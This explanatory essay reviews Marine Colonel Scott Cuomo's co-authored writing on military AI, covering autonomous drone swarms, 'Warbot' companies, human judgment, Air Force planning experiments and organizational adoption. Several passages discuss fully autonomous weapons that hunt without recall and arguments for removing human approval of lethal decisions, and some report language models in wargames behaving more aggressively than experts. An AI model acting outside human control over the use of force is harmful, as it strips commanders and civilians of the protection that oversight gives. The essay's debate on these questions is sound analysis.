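# Scott Cuomo on artificial intelligence, human judgment and military adaptation

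## Who is Scott Cuomo, and what does he say about AI in war?

Scott Cuomo is a colonel in the United States Marine Corps who has written since 2017 about artificial intelligence and how armed forces organize themselves, nearly always with co-authors. With two scholars, Benjamin Jensen and Christopher Whyte, he argues that AI can add to military power but will not rid war of uncertainty or the need for human judgment. Software may sort images, forecast supplies and steer aircraft faster than people do, but it carries the assumptions of whoever built it, and people still have to decide what matters when the information runs out. They argue that an armed force that buys AI without changing its staffs, training, data and habits of command will get little for its money. They still want the American military to adopt AI faster.

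### The officer and his co-authors

Cuomo is an infantryman who graduated from the U.S. Naval Academy, led a rifle platoon, commanded a company and served in combat in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to Marine Military Expos' *Col Scott Cuomo*, a spring 2026 speaker biography. He also directed the Infantry Officer Course and worked as a planner at the headquarters of Marine aviation, a community he later criticized for resisting drones. The Marine Corps then sent him to Georgetown University through a program for strategists, and he earned a doctorate in government there.

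During the Georgetown years he was also the Marine Corps' representative on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on AI and defense, according to the author note to *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare*, an essay by Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo (2023). His name is not on the commission's *Staff List*, so he was probably a liaison for his service rather than a staff member.

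In 2022 Cuomo commanded a reconnaissance battalion and an experimental unit in Estonia, then moved to the Pentagon as senior Marine adviser on new capabilities in the office of the under secretary for policy. He took over Weapons Training Battalion at Quantico, Virginia, on July 26, 2024, at the U.S. Marine Corps' *Weapons Training Battalion Change of Command Ceremony*. There his marines built a training program for FPV drones, small attack aircraft that operators steer through an onboard camera. He had handed over the command by July 1, 2026, when the online magazine War on the Rocks released *How a Team of Marines Built the Corps' FPV Drone Training Program*, a podcast with him and five of those marines.

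Jensen, an Army Reserve officer, teaches strategic studies at the Marine Corps University and is a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Whyte teaches homeland security at Virginia Commonwealth University. An outsider cannot tell how much of the joint argument is Cuomo's own. His War on the Rocks author page, *Scott Cuomo*, lists fifteen items from January 2018 to July 2026, and he is the sole author of one.

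In *On-the-Ground Truth and Force Design 2030 Reconciliation* (2022), which he wrote alone, Cuomo defended the plan under which the Marine Corps gave up its tanks and some of its infantry in favor of missiles, drones and small dispersed units. The paper is not about AI, but it shows that he argues from field trials. He described a battalion that spread over an area of the western United States more than 550 miles long and 225 wide and scouted with its own small drones. He also described a radar in Estonia that failed because of a faulty cable and was working again less than an hour after marines bought a replacement cable in a local town. He invited the plan's critics to come and watch such units at work. The preference for experiments, cheap unmanned aircraft and reorganized units can therefore safely be attributed to him, while he shares the claims about AI, uncertainty and hidden assumptions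 with his two co-authors.

### The vocabulary

Some of the terms go back to Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer whose *On War* came out in 1832. Friction was his word for the accidents, delays and errors that make simple things hard in war, such as a truck breaking down or an order arriving late. Uncertainty is what a commander does not or cannot know about the enemy, the surroundings and the results of an action. Removing one would not remove the other. Human judgment means deciding what matters and what to do when the available information does not settle it.

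A battle network is the set of sensors, communications, people and weapons that together find targets, decide and act. A small one could consist of a drone that spots a missile launcher, the radio link that carries the picture, the officer who approves a strike and the battery that fires. Algorithmic warfare is the use of AI in any part of this, from intelligence and planning to command and weapons.

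*Algorithms at War*, a June 2019 journal article by Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo, uses the political scientist Michael Horowitz's distinction between the hardware and the software of military power. Hardware here means the technology used to fight, and software means the organization, doctrine and training that put it to use, so an AI program counts as hardware. The article's example is the aircraft carrier, which gave navies an advantage only once they had worked out the doctrine, training and recruitment that fitted it into a wider system of naval warfare.

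The same article sorts the uses of AI by the three levels of war in American doctrine. At the tactical level, which covers single battles and engagements, software might warn a unit of a likely attack. The operational level covers campaigns, which connect battles to national aims. Jensen and colleagues gave the example of resupplying a US destroyer, which carries 56 Tomahawk cruise missiles and cannot reload at sea. It must sail to a port that is often days away, and software that forecast the need could shorten the wait. At the strategic level, where leaders decide how to use a state's instruments of power, forecasts of which units will be ready could help a defense secretary weigh the options to put before the president.

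### Swarms first: the articles of 2017 and 2018

Cuomo's earlier articles on autonomous systems had a different emphasis. He wrote them with three other Marine officers: Jeff Cummings, an infantryman, and Olivia Garard and Noah Spataro, who both worked with unmanned aircraft. The articles are advocacy, written when the Marine Corps was coming out of long land campaigns in Iraq and Afghanistan and members of Congress had begun to ask whether it could still land troops on a shore that China defended.

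The first of them, *Open Your Eyes and See the 21st Century MAGTF* (Cuomo, Cummings and colleagues, September 2017), proposed rebuilding the Marine Air-Ground Task Force (MAGTF), the Corps' standard combination of ground troops and aircraft, around a long-endurance armed drone. This "Guardian Angel" would stay overhead, scout, strike and pass data between scattered units. Cuomo and his colleagues wrote that the Corps "must put a premium on persistent connectivity". They acknowledged that the network could be vulnerable and counted on several backup frequencies and 2,500 to 3,000 new information warfare marines to protect it.

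Ian Brown, a Marine helicopter pilot and historian of maneuver warfare, thought they had failed to account for the enemy. In *When the Unblinking Eye Closes*, Brown (2017) argued that a capable opponent would attack the links before the marines reached the shore. He noted that a fault in the F-35 fighter's logistics software had once grounded a whole squadron without any enemy action. Anti-satellite weapons could take away GPS and satellite communication, leaving marines able to steer their drones only within line of sight. The Navy, half blind and under fire, might have to leave. Brown thought the drone was worth pursuing in its own right, but he wanted the Corps to put its effort into "building superior capabilities into our marines as opposed to their machines", above all through simulated training in which units lose their networks and learn to fight on a commander's general intent.

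The four officers answered in December with *Marines, Algorithms, and Ammo* (Cummings, Cuomo and colleagues, 2017), which opens with an imagined disaster in the South China Sea in October 2020. Missiles and drone swarms, each with more than 1,180 drones, destroy an American landing force within an hour. (They probably chose the number because a Chinese company had just flown 1,180 coordinated drones over Guangzhou.) Critics had charged them with putting machines before people, and they replied that they too followed John Boyd, the Air Force colonel whose maxim was people, ideas and hardware, in that order. They said the order sets a priority but does not mean that a service can develop the three separately or one after another. They also pointed out that they had themselves called for the simulated training Brown wanted.

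They answered that an enemy who jams the links also emits, and so reveals his position. Drones at a distance could relay messages. Israel had used unmanned aircraft against Egyptian air defenses in 1973, and a missile fired at a drone can no longer threaten a pilot. Their main proposal was that swarms of autonomous drones should fight first and open the way for the marines behind them. People would set priorities, such as the order of targets and the information wanted, and would program the possible actions in advance, but "ultimately the machine's artificial intelligence optimizes as it sees fit". A marine would be "on the loop", meaning that he would supervise the system and could step in, but would not approve each action.

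This answers Brown's concern about people better than his concern about links. A relay drone also needs a connection, and a marine on the loop can step in only while the connection holds. A weapon that needs no link can get around jamming, and the next proposal included one.

In *Marine Warbot Companies* (June 2018), Cummings, Cuomo and colleagues called for infantry companies armed with swarms of autonomous weapons and loitering munitions, small armed drones that circle until they or their operators find a target. Their case was partly logistical. They cited an estimate by Robert Owen, a retired Air Force colonel, that 36 F-35B fighters flying from forward sites would need 666 tons of cargo a day, more than the Navy could easily spare ships to carry. A company with a hundred or more cheap drones would need far less and be much harder to find. The weapons would have four settings: safe; under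 a marine's control within line of sight; under a marine's control beyond line of sight; and fully autonomous if an enemy cut the control links.

In the fourth setting, nobody could call the weapon back. Humans could control it only before launch, when a leader chose the sector it would hunt in, under rules of engagement fixed in advance. That is presumably why the authors insisted that the Corps carefully select these leaders and teach them how the weapons' algorithms work. That is a lot to ask of a small-unit leader, and the authors did not say how to test whether he had met the requirement.

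In September, Cuomo, Garard and colleagues (2018) illustrated the idea with a scenario in *How the Marines will Help the U.S. Navy and America's Allies Win*. An invasion fleet is 300 miles from an ally's island and closing at 16 knots, so it will arrive in about 20 hours. One Warbot company of some 200 marines is already ashore. Three more companies arrive by aircraft and fast boat, and with ten hours to go the invader faces more than 1,000 people with nearly 1,000 loitering munitions. American and allied leaders then tell the invader about this force. The purpose was to deter the invasion with a threat more believable than a nuclear one, because a president would be more likely to carry it out.

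Ewen Levick, an editor at the *Australian Defence Magazine* and a former soldier, doubted that this fleet would ever sail. In *Marine Warbot Companies are a Right of Boom Solution* he conceded that the companies would fill a gap between the small "trip-wire" forces that allies station forward and nuclear weapons. But he argued that China had little chance of winning such a landing and no need to try one. It had already used fishermen, coast guard ships, oil rigs and friendly news coverage to take reefs in the South China Sea that sit above at least seven undersea cables, always stopping short of war. He asked whether Warbots could "blunt news stories and oil rigs".

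Cuomo, Spataro and colleagues (2018), in *Not Yet Openly at War, but Still Mostly at Peace*, replied that Levick had the concept backwards. They meant the teams chiefly to maintain a constant presence below the level of armed conflict by training with allies, boarding and searching ships, watching sea lanes and helping after disasters. If that failed, the same teams would delay an attack until larger forces came. They sketched such deployments in five places, from the Strait of Malacca to the Bering Strait. The reply is partly persuasive, since an American ship that sails past a reef and goes home changes little. But it defends the teams' presence more than their use of AI, because almost all the peacetime tasks require marines on the spot and hardly any require autonomous weapons.

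Some of this happened in a different form. Cuomo reported in 2022 that the Corps would soon field 3,659 loitering munitions, which he described as remotely piloted, to its infantry and reconnaissance units.

### What had changed by 2019

In the September 2018 article the four officers recommended autonomous weapons partly to "minimize human error". Nine months later, in *Algorithms at War*, Jensen and colleagues warned that human assumptions would remain in the code, where commanders might not notice them. The more layers such a system has, they wrote, the more "ghosts of old assumptions may haunt future logic". They also argued at length that law, bureaucratic habit and service culture would slow the integration of AI into armed forces, and that leaders would still have to reason under uncertainty whatever information the machines provided. Speed had been an argument for swarms in 2017,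 but *Algorithms at War* also treated it as a danger, because it could detach people from the conduct of war in ways that make a crisis less stable.

The same impatience appears in the 2019 article, which criticizes Navy and Marine aviation for resisting even a single armed drone of this kind, although the Air Force had flown them for about 17 years and Marine ground units had been filing urgent requests since 2004. Its sources for this include an article Cuomo wrote in 2017. By 2023, Jensen and colleagues were blaming the stalled progress of military AI more on old organizations and routines than on shortcomings in the technology.

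Cuomo's caution in 2019 may reflect his co-authors and the demands of an academic journal as much as any change of mind. He was already writing along both lines in June 2018, for different purposes and with different co-authors. His piece with Jensen and Whyte on wargaming with AI came out on June 5, and the Warbot article with the other marines on June 28. The ideas are also continuous. The reply to Brown, that a service has to develop people, ideas and hardware together, already contains most of the later argument about the hardware and software of military power. But the articles of 2017 and 2018 don't discuss at any length how a machine that optimizes "as it sees fit" might optimize for the wrong thing.

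## Why would AI leave uncertainty and human judgment in place?

In *Algorithms at War*, Jensen and colleagues explain why military AI appeals to governments. Force costs less to use if software and drones do work that once took many people, and it achieves more if software also predicts and aims better. A state whose swarms could strike before anyone reacted might get its way in a crisis by threat alone. They accept the tactical and operational benefits but call the strategic effects uncertain, for six reasons. Better data and stronger models weaken the complaints that software oversimplifies, inherits bias and copes badly with new situations, but they help much less against an enemy who adapts or a government that refuses to give in.

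### What better data and models can fix

Military estimates usually begin with a count of forces. The RAND analyst Andrew Marshall complained in 1966 that such counts ignore supply, training and the ground an army would fight on. Jensen and colleagues expect software to repeat the error, because any model has to simplify. They give the example of a program that counts every tank when it should count only those that have been recently repaired, have a trained crew and are suited to open desert.

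To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an enemy has 100 tanks. If 70 percent of them run, 80 percent of those have trained crews and 50 percent of those suit the terrain, then 100 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 leaves 28 tanks fit for the battle. The raw count is more than three times that figure. The corrected figure is also uncertain. If each percentage could be ten points higher or lower, it could be anywhere from 17 to 43.

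A programmer can add those factors, and an army can get the figures for its own tanks from its maintenance records, but figures for the enemy's tanks are harder to get. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, a study of the Chinese military's plans for AI, reported that Chinese researchers found suitable data scarce even for their own forces, and that data on an opponent is even harder to obtain. People also falsify numbers. Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, recounts in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* how American units in Vietnam inflated their counts of enemy dead to please their superiors. A later study by General Douglas Kinnard found that only 2 percent of American commanders thought the body count a good measure of success. A better model using the same reports would also have been wrong. Gallitelli concludes that mathematics cannot capture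 the uncertainty and friction of war. Jensen and colleagues, who discuss chance and uncertainty but not friction, claim only that every model rests on simplifying assumptions, which is easier to defend.

Data can also carry prejudice. Jensen and colleagues recall that Google's photo software once put pictures of African Americans in an album titled "Gorillas". They imagine intelligence officers loading hundreds of pictures of enemy fighters in a crowded city into a similarly flawed program and connecting it to drones that attack on sight. They also describe a program for spotting fighters in Afghanistan that learns from old records that include no women or older people, so it never identifies them as fighters.

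An engineer who finds such a fault can often correct it, but nobody can correct an officer's prejudice in the middle of a battle. In a 2025 test, one change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. But someone has to notice the fault first. Google's users could notice the error because they could see their own photographs, whereas after a strike on a city block there may be nobody to report the mistake. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and War*, a report from the think tank where Jensen works, traces AI errors to the training data, the algorithm and the user's reading of the result, and better data would not correct the last of these.

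In 2019 Jensen and colleagues also wrote that deep learning, the method behind most current AI, infers from patterns in past behavior and has trouble with new situations that do not match them. They thought this would matter most at the strategic level, and gave the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as an example. President Kennedy already knew about the Soviet missiles in Cuba. He needed to know how far the Soviet Union would go to protect the launch sites under the threat of nuclear war, and he could not learn this from estimates of the number of missiles or their flight times.

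The example combines two difficulties, solving an unfamiliar problem and predicting what someone else intends. AI has improved a great deal at the first since 2019. Kennedy's advisers had no data on what Nikita Khrushchev would do if the Americans attacked, and a machine would have had none either. Khrushchev may not have known himself. The example therefore shows that the question was hard, but not whether people could answer it better than AI.

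Language models have a poor early record on judgment. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of language models in simulated nuclear crises, cites a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues compared such models with national security experts in a scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, changed their choices with the framing of the scenario and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. The newer models in the 2026 study reasoned with more sophistication, so this weakness may not last.

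### What the enemy and the government decide

An enemy tries to make the software's predictions wrong. Jensen and colleagues argue that every new weapon or tactic prompts a countermeasure, a pattern the British general J. F. C. Fuller called the "constant tactical factor". They expected cheap countermeasures to drone swarms and mentioned experiments by the French military and the Dutch police with eagles that catch drones. Better data on how an enemy fought last month does not remove the uncertainty, because he will have changed by next month, partly in response to the software's use against him.

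People won't necessarily do the adapting. Jensen and colleagues assumed they would when they wrote that adaptation depends on human creativity and judgment, but a wargame they mention in the same article is evidence against this. In September 2017 the China Institute of Command and Control sponsored a contest between human teams and CASIA-Prophet 1.0, a program from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. By Kania's account, the program won 7 to 1. (An online copy of *Algorithms at War* gives the score as 7 to 1.222 because one of Kania's footnote numbers has run into it.) In China Brief's *Learning Without Fighting*, Kania added that the program played with no human intervention and won another round that December, 3 to 1. In April 2018 a different program, Xiao Yi, beat human players 6 to 2. The human players lost all three contests even though they were free to adapt within the rules.

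However, they could not change the rules. A wargame has a fixed set of pieces and an agreed way to win, and the early Chinese contests were fairly simple land battles. A real opponent can use something the rules don't include, such as an eagle. Kania expected the step from game to battlefield to be difficult because actual combat is much more complex. Even within games, the record is mixed. Chen's *Chinese AI plays war games like a human* describes a later program, AlphaWar, that experienced strategists could not tell from a person but that still trailed the best of them in coordinating units and using weapons.

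People also won a recent tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides a fixed force among several places and wins those where he has more than his opponent. *Not Yet* (2026) reports that the best human entries were strong in five places and kept some force in four weaker ones. The language models' plans were plausible but poorly suited to what the other players did. People kept their advantage when the tournament had as many model strategies as human ones. Blotto tests anticipating other players more than adapting to them over time, but both skills matter against an enemy.

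If two opposing armies leave adaptation to machines, each will still face surprises from the other. So uncertainty remains, but that alone does not mean human judgment will still be needed.

Leaders interpret any advice through their own experience. Jensen and colleagues cite research by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, who found that President Carter's personal encounters with Soviet leaders affected him more in 1979 than intelligence estimates of Soviet military power did. They also note that American officials reasoned by analogy with the Korean War when they decided to intervene in Vietnam in 1965. Leaders would have interpreted a better forecast in the same way. This is a good reason to expect less from AI advice, but it is a poor argument for valuing human judgment. If presidents set aside sound estimates in favor of a bad analogy, one could reasonably want the estimates to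 have more weight relative to the president's judgment.

It is harder to argue that AI would remove uncertainty about resolve. Jensen and colleagues point out that military power does not determine which side is more willing to suffer, and that small states often defy much stronger ones when they think their survival is at stake. In 2019 they wrote that Ukraine would not necessarily back down if Vladimir Putin put an autonomous motorized rifle brigade on its border. In February 2022 he sent a far larger army of human soldiers across that border, and Ukraine fought.

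Power does affect resolve, though. A government that attacks with drones risks fewer of its own soldiers and may therefore hold out longer. Even a determined state can lose its army. Software may also get better at estimating how much a population will bear, but a cabinet that reads the estimate can still decide to hold out longer than predicted. Neil Renic, a scholar at the University of New South Wales, asked whether AI could judge the prospects of success and the risk of escalation for leaders considering force. He thought optimism about this was largely misplaced because no system can escape the limits of foresight.

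### What happened when staffs used AI

Since 2025 the U.S. Air Force has compared software with human planners in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the first, AI tools sped up a staff's decisions sevenfold and produced three times as many valid solutions, the trade publication Breaking Defense reported. In the second, people wrote three plans of attack in about 16 minutes and software wrote ten in about eight seconds. Some of the software's plans would not have worked because of subtle faults, such as a sensor unsuited to the weather, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The Air Force judged the software about as accurate as people.

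In the third experiment, in Las Vegas in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel worked on problems such as an airstrike, a damaged air base and a disabled Navy ship adrift. According to the official results Henley gives in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, software wrote plans in under a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

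The comparison favored the software in several ways, and Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, acknowledged most of them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The winning tool's developers had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for it beforehand. The human planners had about 20 pages to absorb and an hour for the problems, and the organizers deliberately put them under stress. Most of the planners knew only air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the staff added airfield closures and delays by hand. Writing options is also only one of 13 steps toward a plan that a force can carry out, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

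Even so, the result weakens the idea that people do better than software when a situation is new. The organizers had chosen problems outside the planners' training, and the planners forgot parts of the briefing while the best software retained all of it. People still supplied the commander's intent and the data, and they prepared the data for the software.

A follow-up in May 2026 again sped up decisions significantly, although *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) noted that the analysis was unfinished. The latest DASH round put a member of the Space Force in charge of a crew that worked with Air Force battle managers. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that workload data supported the organizers' view that both services face the same difficulty of handling a lot of complex data in very little time.

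The Army War College had worse results in July 2025, in two exercises that *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes. A team in a Pacific wargame asked a system running GPT-4o, by then a year-old model, for a plan. The plan looked sound but did not account for resource limits. The players noticed this 30 minutes into the game, and one of them still said, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay. In the other exercise, student strategists worked out a response to a Chinese cyberattack, and neither they nor the system mentioned Taiwan.

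Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason abductively, that is, find a plausible explanation or answer for something without precedent. Their evidence, which they call anecdotal, is too thin to support that conclusion. The students missed Taiwan too, and the scenario did not mention it.

Officers who used language models for everyday staff work drew more modest conclusions. At the Army's Command and General Staff College, AI sped up the text-heavy parts of mission analysis, but people had to check the results for realism, according to Small Wars Journal. A planner at U.S. Forces Japan who used the models in live campaign planning wrote in War on the Rocks that the models made coherent drafts much quicker to produce and revise, but did not determine which of several competing objectives should come first.

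### Does cheap prediction make judgment more valuable?

Economist Avi Goldfarb and political scientist Jon Lindsay would expect this division of labor. They argue that as AI makes prediction easier, the data and judgment that people use alongside it become more valuable, much as cheaper cars raise the demand for fuel.

An invented case shows the difference between prediction and judgment. Software reports a 70 percent chance that a truck is a missile launcher. An officer values destroying a launcher at 10 and puts the harm of hitting a civilian truck at 40. If p is the probability that the truck is a launcher, a strike is worthwhile only when 10p > 40(1 − p), or when p exceeds 80 percent, so he waits. Better sensors might raise the probability to 85 percent, but they cannot determine how much value he should place on destroying a launcher or how much harm he should assign to hitting a civilian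 truck.

Goldfarb and Lindsay also doubt that the predictions will be as good in war as in commerce. In *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, published in The National Interest, they warn against expecting war to offer the conditions that made AI succeed in business. But their case for judgment holds even if the machines predict well. That makes it stronger than much of *Algorithms at War*, in which Jensen and colleagues often defend human judgment by pointing to a shrinking list of things that machines do badly.

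It has a weakness too, because an officer can write down the 10 and the 40 once and software can then apply them to every truck. Someone still exercises judgment, but earlier, and fewer people need to do it. Cuomo's 2018 Warbot proposal worked this way, with rules of engagement fixed before launch.

*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a monograph the Army War College published in August, describes the work left for a smaller staff. Pfaff cites an Army corps whose fire support staff now needs 20 people for work that took significantly more during the Iraq War. In his view, AI redistributes mental work more than it speeds it up, with software sorting data and proposing explanations while people interpret them, weigh the risks and act. He also thinks, against Wilcox and Metcalf, that AI is particularly useful for abductive reasoning. In his example, a model flags armored vehicles that are too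 far apart for a defense and too irregularly spaced for an attack. Soldiers guess that the formation is a feint or a screen for something valuable, such as air defenses, and the model searches for radio signals or supply trucks that would fit either guess.

Pfaff sees a difficulty in knowing when to trust the proposals. If software identifies a tank, someone can check the picture, but nobody can check in advance whether a plan will work or what an enemy intends. Even the outcome may not show whether a plan was sound, because the best available plan can fail and a badly reasoned one can succeed. A good track record is therefore weaker evidence for a planning tool than for an image classifier. This applies to the Air Force's 97 percent, which measures how many plans were judged valid, not how many would have beaten an enemy.

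### The objection from speed

All of this assumes that people have time to judge. On August 26, 2026, the Marine Corps released Ground Combat Element 2040, a strategy for its infantry and other ground units that relies heavily on AI. It says technology "enhances human judgment but never replaces it". The Washington Examiner's *Marines confronted with catch-22 over new AI with human control strategy* (2026) raised the worry that adversaries may not show the same restraint, which could put the United States at a disadvantage.

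Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the Air Force, had gone further in July. Once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, he said, "let the AI do it" (Stassis, *‘Let the AI do it’*, 2026). Some Chinese military thinkers expect a battlefield "singularity", after which people can no longer keep up with machines, according to an article in Lawfare. Paul Scharre, an American defense analyst, thinks war is heading there fast (CNAS, *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War*, 2025). Jensen himself now accepts much of the case for speed. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, which he co-wrote, describes AI that cuts decision time from days to minutes. It calls the traditional staff too slow, but keeps people to manage the systems and verify their recommendations.

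The objection grows stronger as the tools improve, and the Air Force's figures show why. Suppose an officer needs five minutes to check a plan, a number invented here for illustration. When people wrote the plan, writing and checking it would have taken about 24 minutes, and the check was a fifth of that. When software writes the plan in one minute, the check takes five of the six minutes. An enemy who skips the check can act after one minute. If 70 percent of his software's plans are valid, three in ten of his orders are faulty. At 97 percent, three in a hundred are faulty, and many commanders would accept that in return for acting six times as fast.

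The argument for speed is strongest in defense against missiles and drone swarms, where there may be less than five minutes to decide. It is much weaker for the decisions that most worried Jensen and colleagues. The Cuban crisis lasted 13 days, and it is hard to see what Kennedy or Khrushchev would have gained by deciding in one minute. Pfaff replies that an armed force gains its advantage by adapting faster than the enemy, not simply by deciding faster. A side that acts immediately on false information makes its mistake sooner. But software might do some of the adapting too, so this doesn't show that a person has to review a plan before it becomes an order.

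The Marine Corps' "never" therefore goes beyond what the argument supports. Jensen and colleagues give good reasons for people to choose the aims, set the priorities and decide whether to fight, but they do not show that a person must approve every shot. Read strictly, the promise in Ground Combat Element 2040 would rule out the fourth setting of Cuomo's Warbots, in which drones hunt alone once an enemy has cut their links. A looser reading would rule out very little, because the leader who chose the drones' sector before launch would count as having used his judgment.

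## What must an armed force change to gain from AI?

Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo (2022), in *Information in War*, argue that a new information technology helps an armed force only when both its bureaucracy and the profession's ideas about war are open to change. If only one is, the technology ends up in old units, or in new units that fight the old way. The book began in 2015, when senior officers asked Cuomo to work out how new AI programs would change war, as Heather Venable recounts in her Air University review, also titled *Information in War*. Most of the book is a history of how armed forces took up earlier information technologies, which the authors use to imagine the American military in 2040.

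### The theory and its cases

Jensen and colleagues borrow two terms from Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory. Shannon defined channel capacity as the most information a channel can reliably carry in a given time. Jensen and colleagues use it to mean how freely information moves through an organization. In a closed organization, with old software and separate chains of command, few new ideas reach anyone who could act on them. Source coding was Shannon's term for converting a message into an efficient form. In the book, it means the mental schemas through which officers make sense of a new technology until it becomes part of their tacit knowledge, the unwritten beliefs about war that they share. A technology that fits those beliefs has high resonance.

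Shannon's quantities can be calculated, but nobody can measure the Pentagon's channel capacity in bits, so the terms are mainly metaphors here. Venable thought the authors should have distinguished high from low resonance more clearly.

The book has four historical cases:

- Radar, from 1902 to 1941.
- SAGE, the first computerized air defense network, from 1948 to 1956. Its operators supervised a system that could identify aircraft and send interceptors after them.
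- The "revolution in military affairs", an American debate between 1980 and 2000 about precision weapons and information networks. Army leaders embraced the idea and Marine leaders rejected much of it.
- The arming of the Predator drone, from 1993 to 2001. Senior leaders wanted such a weapon, and they had connections to people who understood the technology.

In 2023 the authors adapted the book's four scenarios into essays. Each essay follows a chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking American officer, on the way to work in 2040.

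| | Rigid bureaucracy | Flexible bureaucracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas open to change | Fragmented Development (US Army of the 1990s) | Promise Fulfilled (British radar before the Second World War) |
| Old ideas about war | Stagnation (no single precedent; failed "death rays" and early drones) | Wild Goose Chases (French radar between the wars) |

In the 1990s, the Army's leader, General Gordon Sullivan, wanted to digitize a force built for the Cold War. But he also had to supply troops for Africa, the Middle East and the Balkans, and entrenched interests resisted new kinds of unit. According to Jensen and colleagues, the change he wanted took another generation. They think this outcome is more likely than Wild Goose Chases, and they give Stagnation only a "non-zero chance".

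### British and French radar

In the early 1930s British air policy relied on the threat of retaliation. Stanley Baldwin, soon to be prime minister again, told Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through", so only Britain's own bombers could deter an attack. Cuomo, Jensen and Whyte (2023), in *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part IV*, credit a small group with seeing that deterrence would fail against an enemy willing to keep building bombers. The group included Baldwin himself, the Air Ministry's head of research H. E. Wimperis, the scientist Henry Tizard, the radio engineer Robert Watson-Watt and, later, Winston Churchill.

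The death rays that inventors had offered the government proved infeasible, but radio detection worked. A radar station by itself only tells its operators that aircraft are coming, so the British linked a chain of coastal stations, called Chain Home, to observers, control rooms and fighter squadrons. Controllers could then use detections to give pilots orders. The authors note that even in 1938, fighter pilots could not have known what part they would play, because important pieces of the technology were only then coming together.

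France also had early radar experiments, including those of the radio engineer Pierre David. Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo write in *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part II* (2023) that French leaders could not settle on one line of development or fit radar into their ideas about how to fight. They never expanded the experiments into anything like Chain Home. Money went to scattered projects, and talented people left for private companies.

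The comparison is good evidence that invention is not enough, since both countries could detect aircraft by radio. It is weaker evidence for the two-by-two table. France failed to choose a project, scattered its money and lost staff, which look like faults of organization, yet the paper places it among the flexible bureaucracies. The paper places Britain among the countries with open ideas, although it also says that the bomber mindset predominated there through the mid-1930s. Someone who did not know how the two stories ended might have sorted the countries differently. Geography also mattered. Britain could watch for bombers crossing the sea, while France shared a land border with Germany and fell in 1940 mainly to a ground offensive, which a French Chain Home would not have stopped.

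### What gets in the way

In 2019, in *Algorithms at War*, Jensen and colleagues had already listed legal, organizational, cultural and technical obstacles to military AI. They overstated the legal obstacle when they wrote that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, prohibits developing lethal autonomous systems. The sentence they quote only requires designs that leave commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also suspected that Russia, which called United Nations limits premature, hoped legal restraints would slow only the United States.

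Their example of organizational nostalgia is horse cavalry, whose supporters in the US Army claimed in August 1939 that Polish horsemen could stop tanks by firing at chinks in the armor from 40 to 50 meters. Germany invaded Poland the next month. Routine can distort plans as much as nostalgia. During the Cold War, planners' habits in estimating blast damage affected how many nuclear weapons they thought they needed and contributed to overkill.

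Culture affects which machines a service wants. The Air Force had come to employ more pilots for unmanned aircraft than for manned ones, while fewer than 1,000 of the Marine Corps' 185,000 active-duty members had jobs focused on unmanned systems. Chinese officers, who were used to centralized control, favored more machine autonomy than the Americans did.

The technical obstacle is mostly communication. Amazon can let software do the easy parts of a job and pass the hard parts to people. An armed force that does the same needs a link to those people, which an enemy can disrupt by jamming it or cutting an undersea cable. Hackers are also a danger. In 2011, hard-to-remove malware infected the ground cockpits at Creech Air Force Base that crews used to fly drones over the Middle East. The services also struggled to recruit and keep specialists who could defend such systems, partly because military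 personnel rules suited other kinds of work.

The authors expected armed forces to adopt drone swarms sooner than software for planning wars or judging an enemy's intentions, because swarms fit existing procedures for precision strikes. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) quotes the head of a Ukrainian drone company who in January called the state of swarming "overstated". Targeting software has spread much faster. An American intelligence official said that image recognition had raised the number of targets processed from under 100 a day to 1,000, and adding the language model Claude had raised it to 5,000. The authors were too optimistic about swarms, but their reasoning holds up fairly well, because the software that spread helps the military do more of what it already did.

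### Training, data and command

Armed forces have few usable records of how officers make decisions, and they need such records to train and test software that could help officers decide. In *Wargaming with Athena*, Jensen, Cuomo and Whyte (2018) proposed collecting them from games. Athena was a project at Marine Corps University that used commercial wargames, chosen through a series of tournaments. A player might plan an air assault in support of an amphibious landing, with a voice assistant to remind him of definitions and historical examples. The system would record his choices, such as how he used cover and arranged his fields of fire, and compare them with those of the best players.

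The same games could test new tools. Developers could give some players a program for managing supplies and see whether they did better than players without it. With enough data, Athena would play by itself and propose new tactics, which thousands of people could then try to beat. But commercial games reward what their designers chose to reward, and players' lives aren't at risk, so the records of how officers play may not match how they fight. Games are still a very good place to watch people use AI because mistakes do little harm, and the Army War College players who trusted GPT-4o's faulty plan in 2025 lost only half an hour.

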